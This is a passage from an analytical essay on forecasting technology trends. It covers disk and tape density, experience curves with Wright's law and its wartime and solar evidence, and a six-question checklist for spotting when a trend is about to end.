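Business conditions probably made the wait longer. Kryder had expected disk drives to move into phones and cameras and push out flash. Instead, flash pushed out disk drives, and the market for drives in consumer devices shrank. TrendFocus analysts say that disk makers cut development budgets and staff and moved their money to fewer, less risky projects. TechRadar's *HDD will beat SSD on capacity as 80TB hard drives loom* reports that only three manufacturers survive, down from dozens a few decades ago. With so few competitors, each had less to fear from skipping a generation.

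These pressures do not explain how the slowdown began. The engineer David Rosenthal showed on his DSHR blog (2017) that disk prices departed from their earlier trend in 2010, before the floods in Thailand that people often blame. Seagate was doing very well at the time. Mellor (2026), in *Seagate HAMRing customers*, gives its 2012 revenue as $14.9 billion, more than in 2026, and recalls that large companies barely used flash drives in their data centres then.

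Laboratory results also suggest that the slowdown began with physics. By Lantz's figures, the densities demonstrated in laboratories grew by 34% a year from 2000 to 2008 and by 16% a year from 2008 to 2015. Researchers don't have to make a demonstration cheap or durable, so the halved rate suggests that the physical problem got harder. Growth in product density slowed even more, to 7.6% a year, and cost, reliability and smaller budgets may account for the additional slowdown. This division between causes is rough, because laboratories depend on budgets too.

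### The pick-up since 2024

HAMR has brought growth back, though not to 40% a year. Lantz gives 1,260 Gb per square inch for disk in 2023. Lauhoff and Shahidi put the densest product at about 1,800 Gb per square inch in 2024, and their 2026 talk gives about 2,130 for 2025. By these figures, density grew 18% from 2024 to 2025 and 69% from 2023 to 2025.

A jump like this is expected when a new technique takes over, and two years are too few to establish a new rate. The average since 2012 rose only from 8% a year in the 2025 talk to 8.5% in the 2026 one. One of the 2026 graphs is labelled about 11%, the figure Rosenthal uses in DSHR blog's *Library of Congress Storage Architecture Meeting 2026* (2026). He thinks HAMR could speed up growth significantly, but that Seagate may take longer than it projects.

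In March 2026, StorageNewsletter (2026) reported that Seagate was shipping large numbers of drives of up to 44 TB to two large cloud companies. According to 华商网's *希捷HAMR产能已卖到2028年* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's earnings call, HAMR drives made up 40% of its shipments of high-capacity data-centre drives by July, and 50 TB drives should ship in 2028. Going from 3 TB per disk in early 2025 to 5 TB in 2028 would be growth of 14% to 19% a year, about double the rate of the 2010s and less than half the rate Kryder and Kim assumed.

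Seagate's schedule has already slipped from its 2023 forecast of 50 TB drives by 2026. But in *Mass Capacity Storage in an AI Era* (2026), Jon Trantham, a Seagate researcher, reports a laboratory result of 7 TB per disk, so the next two product generations don't depend on new physics. For later generations, he lists problems that laser heating does not solve. Very small grains lose some of their magnetic strength and differ more in the temperature at which they become writable. His options for 10 TB per disk or more include storing more than two states in each spot. He treats patterned disks, which Kryder's 2006 plan had expected by 2020, as a more distant prospect.

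Denser disks have not made storage cheaper in 2026. Demand from AI data centres has let Seagate raise prices, and most of its output is committed through 2028 (Shilov, 2026, *Seagate to start qualifying record-setting 50TB HDDs in 2027*). On the October earnings call, an analyst observed that the company's cost per terabyte, which used to fall by 15% a year, was now falling by only a few percent. Its finance chief blamed more expensive parts from suppliers (鲍, 2026, *希捷电话会*). A forecaster who used density as a proxy for price would have predicted a fall this year, when prices rose.

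### Tape, with the same physics and much larger bits

Magnetic tape also stores bits in small grains and faces the same three-way conflict, but it is much further from the limit. Lantz gives the size of a bit on LTO-9, a 2021 version of the industry's shared tape format, as 1,150 by 47 nanometres. A bit on a 2023 disk was about 49 by 10 nanometres, so the tape bit covers about 110 times the area. A cartridge holds around a kilometre of tape, so it can store many terabytes at densities that disks reached in the late 1990s.

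In 2009, no one could have told from past growth whether the disk or the tape trend was about to fail. Disk density had been growing by 39% a year, and tape density grew by an average of 34% a year between 1994 and 2018. Disk density roughly doubled over the nine years after 2009, whereas at tape's average rate it would have risen about 14-fold.

Tape also helps test the economic explanation. It is a much smaller business than disk, with 177 exabytes (177 million terabytes) shipped in 2024 compared with about 1,230 exabytes of disk. If a shrinking market and a handful of suppliers were enough to stop density growth, tape should have stalled first.

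Tape's recent rate depends on which tapes are counted. Lauhoff and Shahidi's 2025 talk gives 27% a year for products since 2012, the densest being an IBM tape for large companies at 26 Gb per square inch. The 2026 talk uses LTO-10 instead, at 20 Gb per square inch, and gives 19%. Rosenthal reads 24% off the 2026 graph and thinks that overstates growth since 2017. Tape's growth may therefore be slowing a little, but all three figures are at least twice disk's average.

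Tape engineers can also use disk technology. In 2020, IBM researchers demonstrated 317 Gb per square inch on tape, about 16 times the density of LTO-10, using a read head made for disk drives. Much of the remaining difficulty is mechanical. Tape is flexible and wanders sideways as it runs, and the researchers had to keep the head on tracks 56 nanometres wide. If density grows 19% to 28% a year, products would take 11 to 16 years to reach the demonstrated level. This fits past delays, since the density that tape products reached in 2022 had first appeared in a laboratory in 2006, according to DSHR blog's *Hard Disk Unexpectedly Not Dead* (2025).

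## Experience curves: when cumulative output stands in for the cause

Hard-drive density rose over time, but the passing of time did not cause the increase. An experience curve replaces time with cumulative output, which looks like an answer to premise 3. If cumulative output lowers a product's cost, a forecaster who knows how much more people will make has a reason to expect the trend to continue.

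Under Wright's law, cost = a · Q^(−b), where Q is cumulative output, and the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−b). *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (Ouassou, Straus and colleagues, 2021) recounts Wright's finding that the labour needed per aircraft fell by 20% with each doubling of output, which corresponds to b = 0.32. At that rate, after ten doublings, or about a thousandfold rise in output, cost falls to 0.8¹⁰, about 11% of its starting level.

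Errors in the learning rate compound with each doubling of cumulative output. Ten doublings bring cost down to 20% of its starting level at a learning rate of 15%, and to 6% at 25%. Ouassou and colleagues reviewed published rates for energy technologies and found that the uncertainty in a rate was often as large as the rate itself.

### Two laws that past data barely separate

Nagy and colleagues tested their six formulas on held-out data from 62 technologies with records of 10 to 39 years. Wright's law did best, and Moore's law, in the broad sense that cost falls by a steady percentage each year, came close behind. Forecast errors varied about ten times more between technologies than between formulas.

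One of the six formulas, from the economist William Nordhaus, gave time and cumulative output separate effects, so in principle it could have shown how much each contributed. It fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison.

Output grew roughly exponentially in almost every record. The law relating cost to cumulative output then coincides with the law relating cost to time, so no amount of such data can show whether output or something else that changes with time is lowering the cost.

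The tests in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* gave Wright's law an advantage by using the true later output figures, which no real forecaster has in advance. Even so, Wright's law beat Moore's law only slightly across 51 technologies.

Adding up all past output also hides the ups and downs that could separate the two laws. If yearly output grows at a rate g with random changes of typical size σ, the random changes in cumulative output have a typical size of only

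σ · √tanh(g/2).

If output grows 10% a year, the factor multiplying σ is about 0.22. Swings of 20% in yearly output then produce swings of about 4.5% in the cumulative total, so even a sharp recession barely shows up on an experience curve.

When cost and cumulative output both change exponentially, b is the yearly fall in the logarithm of cost divided by the yearly growth in the logarithm of cumulative output. A product whose cost falls slowly can therefore have an oddly high learning rate if its cumulative output also grows slowly. In the same data, polypropylene got about 10% cheaper a year while its cumulative output grew by about half each year, which gives a learning rate of 17%. Neoprene rubber got only 2% cheaper a year, but its cumulative output grew by 1.5%, which gives a learning rate of 63%.

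Doubling the output of neoprene is unlikely to cut its cost by almost two thirds. More likely, something other than output was making neoprene slightly cheaper each year. The estimates of output from before the records begin also raise the learning rates of slow-growing products.

### Cheaper products also sell more

An experience curve can also run backwards, because a lower price brings in more buyers. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, use a simple model by Nordhaus to show the effect. In it, the exponent that an analyst would measure is

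measured b = (a + b · d) / (d + ε · a),

where b is the true effect of output on cost, a is the yearly fall in cost from outside causes, d is the yearly growth in demand for reasons unrelated to price, and ε is the percentage rise in sales for each 1% cut in price. The measured exponent equals the true one if a is zero.

Now suppose that output has no effect on cost, so b = 0. Cost falls 5% a year because of better materials from other industries, demand would grow 5% a year even at a constant price, and each 1% price cut raises sales by 1%. Output then grows 10% a year, and the measured exponent is 0.05/0.10, or 0.5. That is a learning rate of 29%, and the curve would fit very well. But a government that paid for extra production, hoping to move down this curve, would not reduce the cost.

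### Wartime production as a test

Lafond and colleagues studied American military production during the Second World War because demand changed for reasons other than price and output did not grow smoothly. Defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, and orders later fell. The official criteria for placing contracts included price in 1940, but by March 1942 there were only three criteria, with speed of delivery at the top, and price was not among them.

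Ford began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943 and was building 400 a month by September. Output had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the labour needed per car kept falling. At Boeing's Seattle plant, by contrast, Mishina found that productivity stopped improving when the company cut production. Lafond and colleagues report that the Boeing result does not hold in their wider data.

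They assembled three datasets and estimated the effect of cumulative output with and without a separate time trend. The table shows the estimates as learning rates.

| Data | Learning rate, output only | Learning rate, with a time trend | Share of the cost decline due to the time trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours for 152 ships, aircraft and vehicles | 16% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs of 523 military products | 7% | 4% | 60% |
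| Contract prices, by branch of the War Department | 12% | 7% | 54% |

Output therefore lowered costs, but it accounted for only about half of the decline. Using an experience curve to estimate the effect of extra production would have overstated that effect in all three datasets, by nearly a factor of two in the last two.

The result for contract prices is the weakest. Lafond and colleagues left out the branch that bought common goods such as clothing, because its prices rose as output accumulated. When they gave each remaining branch its own time trend, the estimated effect of output disappeared, though the estimates were too imprecise to rule out the original figure.

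The time trend also includes the effects of factors the model leaves out. In the labour data it is a fall of about 23% a year, far more than ordinary technical progress would bring, so it probably includes the effect of new machinery that factories installed during the war. Lafond and colleagues had no monthly data on research spending, so the trend may include its effects too. Since wartime factories mostly made large numbers of fixed designs, the results may not apply as well to products that engineers keep redesigning.

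### Costs that cannot fall

Experience usually lowers only some of a product's costs. Ouassou and colleagues give a version of Wright's law for this case:

cost = C₀ · [(1 − α) + α · (Q/Q₀)^(−b)],

where C₀ is the starting cost, Q₀ is the starting cumulative output and α is the share of the cost that can fall. Suppose that 40% of the cost is fixed and the other 60% has a learning rate of 20%. Ten doublings then cut the total only to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.107, or 46%.

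| Doublings of output | Cost if all of it can fall | Cost if 40% is fixed | Fall during the latest doubling, with 40% fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 88% | 12% |
| 3 | 51% | 71% | 10% |
| 5 | 33% | 60% | 8% |
| 10 | 11% | 46% | 3% |
| 20 | 1% | 41% | 0.4% |

An ordinary backtest would probably miss the problem. An analyst who fitted a plain experience curve to the first three doublings would get a learning rate of about 11%. Using that rate, the analyst would forecast a cost at the fifth doubling of 56% of the starting cost. The true figure is 60%, so the forecast would be excellent by the standards of cost forecasting. At the tenth doubling, the forecast would be 32% and the true figure is 46%.

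The decline in total cost can slow even when no part of the cost is completely fixed. Ouassou and colleagues describe a study of electrolysers, machines that use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. In one type, the plates that separate neighbouring cells made up 51% of the initial cost of a cell and had a learning rate of 18%. After production had risen a thousandfold, their share was 24%, and parts with lower learning rates made up most of the cost.

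A cost floor can also move. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* traces American coal power back to 1882. Early plants turned less than 3% of the energy in coal into electricity. The average reached 32–34% by the 1960s and stayed there for about fifty years. With efficiency flat, fuel cost depended mainly on the price of coal, which had fluctuated for more than a century without a long-term trend. Even if plants became much cheaper to build, the price of coal would set a floor under the cost of electricity, and the floor would rise and fall with that price.

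### The solar price plateau

Solar panels are probably the best-known success of Wright's law, but their prices stopped following the curve for several years. The Economist's *Silicon rally* (2008) reports that Germany greatly increased its solar subsidies in 2004 and demand surged. Producers of pure silicon, the main material in most solar cells, couldn't keep up, and panel prices stopped falling. According to MIT Technology Review's *Solar Costs Heading Down* (2008), the spot price of silicon rose from $24 a kilogram in 2003 to $400 in 2007. Silicon came to make up as much as a third of the cost of a panel.

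At its long-run growth rate of about 37% a year, cumulative output would almost double twice in four years. With a learning rate of 20%, prices should have fallen by about a third. *Cost- and Price Dynamics of Solar PV Modules* shows that prices in 2008 and 2009 were instead clearly above the curve that had described the industry since 1979. The subsidy had raised output, which should have made panels cheaper, but it had also raised the price of their main ingredient.

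The plateau did not last, so it doesn't count as a break. *Are recent declines in solar PV module prices sustainable?* reports that prices fell from over $4 a watt at the start of 2008 to under $0.80 by the end of 2013. Candelise, Winskel and Gross (2013), in *The dynamics of solar PV costs and prices*, describe the decade as a series of rises or plateaus followed by rapid falls, rather than steady progress along a curve.

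A forecaster in 2008 who had only the price record could not have known whether the trend was over. People who followed the silicon market forecast correctly because they knew why prices had stopped falling. The Economist and MIT Technology Review both expected new silicon supplies to bring costs down, and Nagy and colleagues reported that industry experts thought the price rise would be short-lived.

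### Coal plants and the Model T

The cost of building American coal plants, per kilowatt of capacity, fell by a factor of 5.4 between 1902 and 1970, then doubled by 1987. Farmer and Lafond date the reversal to around 1980, but the longer record in the study of coal-fired electricity shows it about ten years earlier. Wright's law with a positive learning rate can't produce any rise in cost, because cumulative output never goes down.

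Several changes made power plants more expensive to build. From 1970, new laws required plants to cut pollution. The economists Paul Joskow and Nancy Rose estimated that sulfur scrubbers added about 15% to the cost of a plant and cooling towers about 6%. Generating units also got smaller, which would have raised costs by about 41% between 1970 and 1989, based on their estimate of economies of scale. Multiplied together, these effects give a rise of about 72%, but costs actually rose 106% over that period. Longer construction times and lower productivity in the building industry may explain some of the rest, but Joskow and Rose couldn't account for a large part of it. Their estimates of economies of scale also varied a lot depending on how they grouped the plants.

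A plant with scrubbers also does a job that plants in 1960 did not, so the later costs are for a somewhat different product. The study of coal-fired electricity makes the same point about Ford's Model T. Its cost fell smoothly for almost two decades and followed Wright's law quite well, because Ford kept making much the same car. When the company replaced it with better models in the late 1920s, costs went up. A backtest on the Model T would have looked excellent until its last year, but it would not have shown how long buyers would keep wanting the car.

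### Whose output counts

Nuclear power is the usual example of a technology that got more expensive as people built more of it. Tighter safety rules are a common explanation, and Ouassou and colleagues list them among the factors that can raise the cost of energy technologies over time. But Atouife and Jenkins (2026), in *The structure of technological learning*, point to South Korea as evidence that one country can learn to build reactors more cheaply even while costs rise worldwide, a pattern that a count of all the world's reactors would hide.

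Anyone who fits an experience curve has to decide whose output to count, and Atouife and Jenkins show how much this choice matters for electrolysers. The stack, the core of an electrolyser, comes in two main commercial types. Alkaline stacks use fairly cheap materials such as nickel, and the chemical industry already has most of the world's 24 gigawatts of them. Proton exchange membrane (PEM) stacks need platinum and iridium, and only about 1 gigawatt exists.

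Suppose a PEM stack costs $600 per kilowatt and the learning rate is 20%. Halving the cost takes about 3.1 doublings, or 8.6 times the starting cumulative output. If experience with either type lowers the cost of both, their combined capacity has to grow from 24 gigawatts to about 200, which means spending about $60 billion on stacks. If only PEM production makes PEM stacks cheaper, PEM capacity has to reach just 9 gigawatts, which means spending $3 billion.

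The gap widens for a target of $100 per kilowatt, roughly what Chinese alkaline stacks cost now. Reaching it would take 6,180 gigawatts and $890 billion with shared experience, but 287 gigawatts and $41 billion with separate experience. For comparison, companies had announced 520 gigawatts of electrolysis projects by 2024 but had made final investment decisions on only 20.

Separate learning makes the PEM target look easier, but it also means that buying alkaline stacks does not make PEM stacks cheaper. If Western and Chinese factories don't learn from each other either, each group has to pay for its own doublings of cumulative output. This may already be happening with wind power. Baumgärtner and Farmer forecast the costs of Western and Chinese turbines separately because Chinese turbines now cost about a third as much.

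Most of the cost of an electrolysis project lies outside the stack, in supporting equipment and in design, permits and construction. Atouife and Jenkins assume a learning rate of 10% for these costs. If the learning is local, the United States would have to build about 54 gigawatts itself, at a cost of $64 billion, to bring them down to $1,000 per kilowatt. If the learning is global, the world would have to build 189 gigawatts, but the United States would benefit even if it built none of that capacity.

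These choices can change the forecast cost of American hydrogen in 2030 by about $0.75 a kilogram, while hydrogen from natural gas costs around $1 a kilogram. Atouife and Jenkins think several versions are defensible, and the industry is too young for anyone to choose between them by backtesting.

### Subsidies and halts in production

A well-fitting experience curve supports a forecast as long as output keeps growing as before, the product does the same job, and input prices follow the same pattern. The forecast then doesn't depend on whether output is the real cause, but that question matters a lot to a government deciding whether to pay for extra output, or to anyone who wants to know what would happen if production stopped.

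In the 51-technology dataset, the logarithm of solar module prices fell by 0.121 a year while the logarithm of cumulative output grew by 0.318, which gives a learning rate of 23%. The table shows how the price after ten years, as a share of today's price, depends on which of three causes is assumed for that fall.

| What lowers the price | Output grows as before | Output grows as before, plus one extra doubling | Production stops for ten years |
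|---|---|---|---|
| Output only | 30% | 23% | 100% |
| Half output, half time | 30% | 26% | 55% |
| Time only | 30% | 30% | 30% |

All three explanations fit the long-run trend equally well and give the same forecast if nothing changes. If a subsidy pays for an extra doubling of cumulative output, modules become 23%, 12% or 0% cheaper, depending on the explanation. If production stops, the forecasts differ by a factor of more than three. The wartime evidence supports something like the middle row, though the split probably varies a lot between products.

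Lafond and colleagues discuss a study of the chemical industry in which costs followed output most closely for products that had their own research projects. Companies have more reason to pay for such research when they expect to sell a lot, so some of the apparent learning from past production may be a response to expected sales. If so, a subsidy that companies expect to end soon would probably lower costs less than the curve implies, and an announcement that production will stop could slow progress before output falls.

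Solar power will probably test the two laws before long. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that at current growth rates, solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036, so growth has to slow before then. Their forecast of $8 per megawatt-hour for solar in 2050 assumes cost keeps falling with time. If cost depends on output, slower growth would leave the 2050 cost at $12 to $15. They consider this difference small compared with the uncertainty in either forecast, so even with the slowdown, it may take many years to tell which law is right.

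## Features that came before the end of a trend

Clock speeds, disk density and the cost of coal power all had good records just before their trends broke. In each case the past figures gave no warning, but people could have found one by looking at how the technology worked. Put together, those warnings turn premise 3, the claim that whatever kept a trend going is still in place, into six questions that a forecaster can try to answer in advance:

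1. Is a known limit only a few doublings away?
2. Does the measure include a part that can't improve, like the fixed costs of wind farms?
3. Does the measure depend on another trend continuing?
4. Does it rely on one technique, with no successor nearly ready for mass production?
5. Do inputs such as money, energy or researchers have to grow faster than the economy to keep up the pace?
6. Have buyers begun to want something else?

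A forecaster can turn a known limit into a date, because the time left at the old pace is

years left = doubling time × log₂(limit / current value).

In 2009, disks stored roughly 500 gigabits per square inch, and perpendicular recording had a limit of about 1,200, which left room for 1.3 doublings. Density was growing 39% a year, or doubling every 2.1 years, so at that rate it would reach the limit in less than three years. Growth slowed at about that time.

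The table applies the six questions to three trends that broke and to tape density, which is still growing.

| Feature | Clock speed (stalled about 2004) | Disk density (slowed about 2010) | Coal power (costs rose from about 1970) | Tape density (still growing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit close | shorter steps could add only a factor of 1.6 | just over one doubling left | efficiency had levelled off at about a third | bits still about 110 times the size of a disk's |
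| Part that can't improve | threshold voltage, because of leakage | write field, already as strong as materials allow | price of coal | none known |
| Depends on another trend | falling supply voltage | ever-smaller magnetic grains | ever-larger generating units | uses heads developed for disks |
| No successor ready | nothing to replace the silicon transistor | laser-assisted recording came about 12 years late | unclear | disk techniques available to borrow |
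| Inputs outgrow the economy | heat per area doubled each generation | no, makers cut their budgets | unclear | unclear |
| Buyers want something else | Intel conceded in 2002 that speed wasn't everything | phones and cameras took flash memory | new laws required cleaner plants | no sign |

Clock speed shows all six features, disks five, coal power four and tape one. Some of the entries fit their features only loosely, because heat is not an economic input in the usual sense and a law against pollution is not quite a change in what buyers want. Someone filling in the table in 2002 would probably have been unsure about several entries that look obvious now.

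### A limit that chip makers kept passing

The list also has to avoid false alarms about trends that are going to continue. Moore's law is the hardest test of this because people have announced its end so often. Many of those announcements concerned optical lithography, in which chip makers print circuits by shining light through a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating. The smallest detail they can print determines how many transistors fit on a chip.

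The best account of the early predictions is by Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*. Around 1978, experts worked out the limit of optical lithography from two formulas:

smallest detail = k × wavelength / NA

depth of focus = 0.5 × wavelength / NA²

NA, the numerical aperture, measures the size of the lens. The factor k depends on the coating and the process, and was then about 1. Depth of focus is how far the chip's surface can be from the ideal position before the image blurs, and manufacturers wanted it to be at least three times the smallest detail. Combining the formulas at that minimum gives 0.5/NA² = 3/NA, so NA could not exceed about 0.167. Dividing 0.24 micrometres, the shortest wavelength that experts thought practical, by 0.167 gives 1.44 micrometres. On this reasoning, optical lithography would stop at details of about 1.4 micrometres, and X-rays or electron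 beams would replace it before the end of the 1980s.

The machines of the time could print details of about 2.6 micrometres. Shrinking them to 1.44 micrometres would raise density 3.3-fold, or 1.7 doublings, so the formula for years left gives about three and a half years. Optical lithography actually stayed at the leading edge for about 40 more. According to Semiconductor Digest, makers eventually used ultraviolet light to print patterns of about 45 nanometres, 32 times finer than the supposed 1.44-micrometre limit and about ten doublings of density beyond it.

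The physics formulas were correct, but the numbers people put into them changed. The limit on lens size came partly from a machine design that focused light with mirrors, and machines with glass lenses replaced it after 1978. Nikon and Canon then learned to make much larger lenses. Manufacturers learned to work with a depth of focus about equal to the smallest detail, which allowed an NA of 0.5. Better coatings and process control brought k down to 0.8 in factories and below 0.5 in laboratories. By 1994 the calculated limit had dropped to about 0.2 micrometres, and experts again expected the end within three or four years.

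Unlike the floor on transistor leakage, these numbers were not fixed by nature. So before treating a limit as a warning, a forecaster should ask which of its numbers are constants of nature and which only describe current practice. Henderson thinks people in mature industries find this hard, because after years of small improvements they stop noticing the assumptions they work under.

### Dated predictions of the end

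Only some of the alarms concerned optical lithography. Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies* (2014) collects several alarms that panellists recalled at an industry meeting. Chip History's *When the death of Moore's Law was greatly exaggerated* is a later retrospective by G. Dan Hutcheson, an industry analyst who wrote about these fears for Scientific American in 1996. The table also includes a survey that the Computer History Museum cites.

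| Date | Prediction | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1978 | Optical lithography stops at 1.4 micrometres | Makers passed that in the 1980s | Henderson |
| 1986 | Optical lithography is dead | Still the standard method in 2014 | Semiconductor Engineering |
| 1994 | The limit is 0.2 micrometres, three or four years away | Makers passed that too | Henderson |
| 1996 | Billion-dollar factories show that barriers are close | Factories cost ten times as much two decades later, and makers still build them | Chip History |
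| About 2004 | The share of working chips will keep falling after the 180-nanometre generation | Yields were good five generations later | Semiconductor Engineering |
| About 2015 | Only a quarter of chip executives expect the law to continue for the foreseeable future | Transistor counts kept rising, but density now takes over three years to double | Computer History Museum |

The executives in the last row were at least partly right. The museum itself expected the law to last through the end of the decade, citing Intel's plans to move from 14-nanometre to 7-nanometre chips. But Intel's 7-nanometre process did not reach products until 2023, after the company had renamed it.

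Whether an announcement counts as a false alarm can also depend on the measure. Hackaday's *Exponential Growth in Linear Time* (2015) argued that the expectations behind Moore's law had already ended "quietly, sometime around 2005", which fits clock speeds much better than transistor counts. In September 2022 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called Moore's law dead while defending the price of new graphics cards. Pat Gelsinger disagreed while running Intel and trying to win customers for its factories. Both men had a commercial interest in their claims, but they could also have been using different measures, since cost per transistor and transistors per chip needn't move together.

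Hutcheson puts his own record on Moore's law at 38 to 0, which counts repeated predictions about one trend. Someone who had predicted every year from 1971 that clock speeds would keep rising would have been 32 to 0 in 2003. Both records show that predicting a trend will continue for another year is usually right, which is true of every trend that lasts a long time.

Mark Bohr, a senior engineer at Intel, joked that the end of Moore's law "is always 10 years away", as The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore* recalls. One explanation is that engineers can usually see about ten years' worth of solutions in laboratories and nothing definite after that. If so, an apparent limit on the technology is often a limit on how far ahead anyone can plan, and it moves forward a year every year.

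### Successors that arrive late

The old growth rate in disk density ended when no successor technology was ready, but a similar delay did much less to slow progress in chips. Hogan reported in *How Low Can You (Optically) Go?* (December 2002) that advanced chipmaking machines were expected to use extreme ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of 13.4 nanometres, by the end of the decade. Chipmakers first used it in volume production in 2019. In the meantime, they printed finer features with 193-nanometre light by putting water between the lens and the chip, redesigning the masks and printing a layer in several passes.

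So along with the fourth question, we also need to ask how much the old technique can still be improved. Disk makers had only shingled tracks, which added about 18%, while chip makers had several improvements they could combine.

A successor can also look unready because the old technique keeps improving. The first X-ray lithography machines were meant to print details of 1 to 1.5 micrometres, but by 1994 they had to print details of 0.1 micrometres to be worth buying. IBM alone had spent over a billion dollars on them. SemiWiki calls X-ray lithography a blind alley, based mostly on the false assumption that optical lithography could never print details below 0.25 micrometres.

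Competition from a successor may even speed up improvement in the old technology. Henderson cites work showing that iceboxes, gas lighting and steam locomotives all improved sharply when refrigerators, electric light and diesel engines threatened them. But this may not be typical. Sood, James and colleagues studied 25 technologies in six markets, including batteries, printers and lamps, in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (2012). As the number of rival technologies in a market grew, each one's improvements became smaller and less frequent.

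### Eighteen times as many researchers

Moore's law clearly has the fifth feature. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculated that doubling the density of chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They count "effective" researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, so that pay rises don't inflate the figure. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), a news report on an earlier version of the paper, puts the fall in output per researcher at about 6.8% a year, which compounds to a factor of 18 in a little over 40 years.

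The record of transistor density shows none of this. As the blog Nintil points out, the paper accepts that measures like Moore's law advanced as usual, and examines how much research effort the advance took. A backtest on that record would give the same result whether the number of researchers had stayed constant or risen 18-fold.

Chip research effort had to grow by about 7% a year to keep the pace, while the American economy grew by about 3%. No input can outgrow the economy forever. But chip research began as such a small part of the economy that, at these rates, its share would take almost 60 years to rise tenfold. The gap in growth rates has been a warning sign for 40 years already, and it could be correct without helping to predict whether the trend will end in the next 20.

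It does help to show what an end would look like. Growth in density is the number of researchers multiplied by what each one achieves. Suppose that each achieves less because the easy improvements go first, so that productivity falls with progress and not with the calendar. If the number of researchers stopped growing, the doubling time after t years would be

2 × (1 + 0.068t) years.

That is 3.4 years after one decade and 4.7 years after two. Under this assumption, a freeze on research budgets would cause a gradual slowdown that would be hard to tell from scatter for years.

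### Roadmaps and shared expectations

Research budgets grew that fast partly because companies believed in the trend. A new generation of chips needs light sources, lenses, masks, coatings and design software from many firms at about the same time. A lens maker that is ready two years before the other firms earns nothing from being early. A shared roadmap with dates gives each supplier a reason to expect that the others will be ready too.

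Chip makers adopted Moore's forecast as a target, and Mollick (2006) describes how meeting such targets strengthens people's faith in the law. Rivalry adds to the pressure because companies try to beat published dates. Semiconductor Engineering reports that the chip industry has tended to bring new generations into production ahead of its own roadmap.

Expectations can end a trend as well as sustain it. Henderson recounts Clayton Christensen's finding, from his study of disk-drive makers, that a company's prediction of a limit could fulfil itself because managers moved money to a competing technology. Optical lithography survived IBM's bet on X-rays because other companies kept improving lenses. An industry with only two or three companies is less protected, since one shared mistake about a limit could stop most of the work.

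For premise 3, this means it is reasonable to check whether people still believe in a trend and are still paying for it. But belief only helps with problems that money can solve. The roadmap's projection of 28.8 GHz was as official as its projections for transistor density, and it had no effect on leakage.

### Aircraft speed

Lists like this one fit the cases that suggested them, so they need testing on others. The speed of passenger aircraft is a good test case because people in the 1950s extrapolated it far beyond what followed. The Douglas DC-3, which entered service in 1936, cruised at about 330 km/h, and the Boeing 707 of 1958 at about 900, so speed doubled roughly every 15 years. Continuing that trend to 2018 gives 14,400 km/h, more than 11 times the speed of sound, but airliners that year still flew at about 900 km/h.

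The limit was close and well known. Drag rises steeply near the speed of sound, which is about 1,060 km/h at jet cruising altitude, so by the formula the trend had less than four years left in 1958. But someone at the time could have argued that the limit was not real, because military aircraft were already flying at twice the speed of sound. Concorde, the supersonic airliner that carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, flew at about 2,150 km/h, but airlines put only 14 into service because it burned so much fuel per passenger. Semiconductor Digest concludes from Concorde that physical constraints combine with economics to limit exponential progress.

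Buyers' preferences were much harder to predict. Airlines had rushed to buy jets because they were fast, and in the 1960s they reserved dozens of Concordes, but they cancelled nearly all of those reservations in the 1970s. Anyone answering Question 6 would therefore have got it wrong until a few years before supersonic travel failed as a business.

Semiconductor Digest used an analogy with Concorde to argue that 193-nanometre light had become the economic limit on affordable chips. Makers have since moved their most advanced chips to extreme ultraviolet light. The analogy explains aircraft well, but it produced another wrong forecast about chips.

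### DNA sequencing

The cost of reading a human genome, by contrast, began to fall faster. The US National Human Genome Research Institute puts it at about $95 million in September 2001 and $7.1 million in October 2007, a fall of about 35% a year, close to the pace of Moore's law. By January 2011 the cost was $21,000. Extending the earlier trend would have given a forecast of $1.8 million, 85 times the actual cost.

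The six questions look for signs that a trend is ending, so at best the answers could have shown that this one was safe, and they would have done that fairly well. Laboratories had relied on an ageing method from 1977, but from 2005 companies sold its successor, machines that read hundreds of thousands of DNA fragments at once. The sharp fall in sequencing costs began when the large sequencing centres switched to these machines, so a ready successor was visible at least two years ahead. The size of the fall was not foreseeable, and nothing on the list would have suggested that costs were about to halve every five months.

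Then the trend broke again, and the cost fell only 12% a year, from about $1,250 in late 2015 to $525 in 2022. By that time a single company, Illumina, dominated the market for sequencing machines. Weak competition is not one of the six features, although it could have been inferred from the disk industry, which had only three makers left.

### Fitted S-curves as an alternative

A forecaster could fit an S-curve and read the ceiling off it instead of asking about causes. Sood and colleagues tested this method along with several others. They fitted each method to the records of 25 technologies without the last five years, then compared the forecasts with what happened in those years. They measured each technology by the best product on sale, for example the lamp that gave the most light per watt.

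| Method | Median error (natural log units) | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.45 | factor of 1.57 |
| Logistic S-curve | 0.27 | factor of 1.31 |
| No change at all | 0.24 | factor of 1.27 |
| Steps and waits (their own model) | 0.20 | factor of 1.22 |

The S-curve easily beat the exponential, but assuming no progress did slightly better than either, so the result is weak evidence for ceilings. The exponential's poor score should not count for too much, because the test covers only one five-year window, which included a recession. Measuring progress by the best product on sale also favours a forecast of no change over short spans, because the best product often stays the same for years and then improves suddenly.

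Long flat periods between improvements make it hard to tell when a trend has ended. In 2005 Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis argued, from 14 technologies, that performance tends to jump after long flat periods instead of following a single S-curve. In the 2012 study the average wait between improvements was a little over one year for magnetic storage and almost 20 years for ordinary light bulbs. A fitted S-curve would show a ceiling after ten flat years, even though a wait that long was normal for light bulbs.

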